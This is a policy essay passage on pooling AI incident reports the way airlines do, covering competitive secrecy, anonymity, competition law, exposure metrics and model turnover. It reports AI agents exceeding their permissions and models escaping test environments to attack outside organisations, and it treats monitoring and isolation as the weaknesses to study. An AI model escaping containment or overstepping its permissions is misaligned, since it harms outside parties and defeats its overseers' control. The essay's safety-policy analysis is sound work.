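Sharing hazard information can be harder for AI developers than for airlines because a model's most hazardous capability may also be its main selling point. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is valuable to both security teams and criminals. If a developer reports that an unreleased model broke out of a test, rivals therefore learn how capable the model is. Developers can partly avoid this by sharing how the test environment failed and leaving out the model's performance. Like airlines, they also have some interest in preventing each other's accidents, because a disaster at one could bring stricter rules for all of them, but that incentive is weaker when being first to release a model is worth billions.

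**Trade secrets and anonymity.** To explain why a model misbehaved, a company may have to describe how it trained the model, which could reveal trade secrets. Anonymous data eased similar fears among airlines, but anonymity works less well with only a few leading AI developers. For example, if five companies pool reports of models escaping test environments and the total is 12, a company that had one escape knows that the other four had 11. If the press has already reported nine at one rival, the company can work out that the remaining three had two between them. ASIAS has 45 airlines, so a member can infer much less from its totals. An AI pool could publish causes and warnings without counts, or wait several months before releasing figures, but members would still have to trust whoever held the full records.

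EU competition law restricts rivals from exchanging information that could reduce competition, such as future prices or release dates. Because a mistake would be expensive, a company's lawyers may forbid even a legal exchange. A warning about a security flaw is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay a product. An independent body could also collect the data so that rivals never see each other's plans. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement suggests that the obstacle is manageable for a narrow range of hazards. The AI Office could help by working with the Commission's competition officials to publish guidance on what developers may safely share.

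AI has no agreed measure of exposure. Aviation can divide accidents by the number of flights, but AI has no obvious equivalent. In an invented example, two companies each have ten incidents in which an agent exceeds its permissions.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Average length of a task | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 50 |
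| Incidents per million hours | 100 | 25 |

Company A looks five times safer per task, but Company B looks four times safer per hour. Neither measure accounts for what the agents could reach, and an hour with access to a power grid is more dangerous than an hour of editing text. Companies could also choose whichever measure makes them look safer.

This obstacle limits comparisons between companies more than it limits learning from incidents. ASIAS doesn't calculate rates from pilots' reports either, and CAST's first team worked from only ten accidents. Analysts could identify common causes from a pool of AI incidents long before anyone agreed on a rate, though it would be much harder to show that the fixes worked.

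An airliner may fly for decades, so a lesson about its warning system stays useful. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessor couldn't. Old incident data may then make the new model look safer than it is, and a fix for one company's model may not work on another's.

Still, many causes lie outside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic use different models, but at each company a model reached the internet from a test and attacked outside organisations. The weaknesses to compare are in how companies isolate their tests, how they monitor agents and how quickly they notice an escape, and these weaknesses will probably outlast any single model. The AI Office has now questioned both companies about the same kind of failure, so it may already have the information for a first joint analysis.
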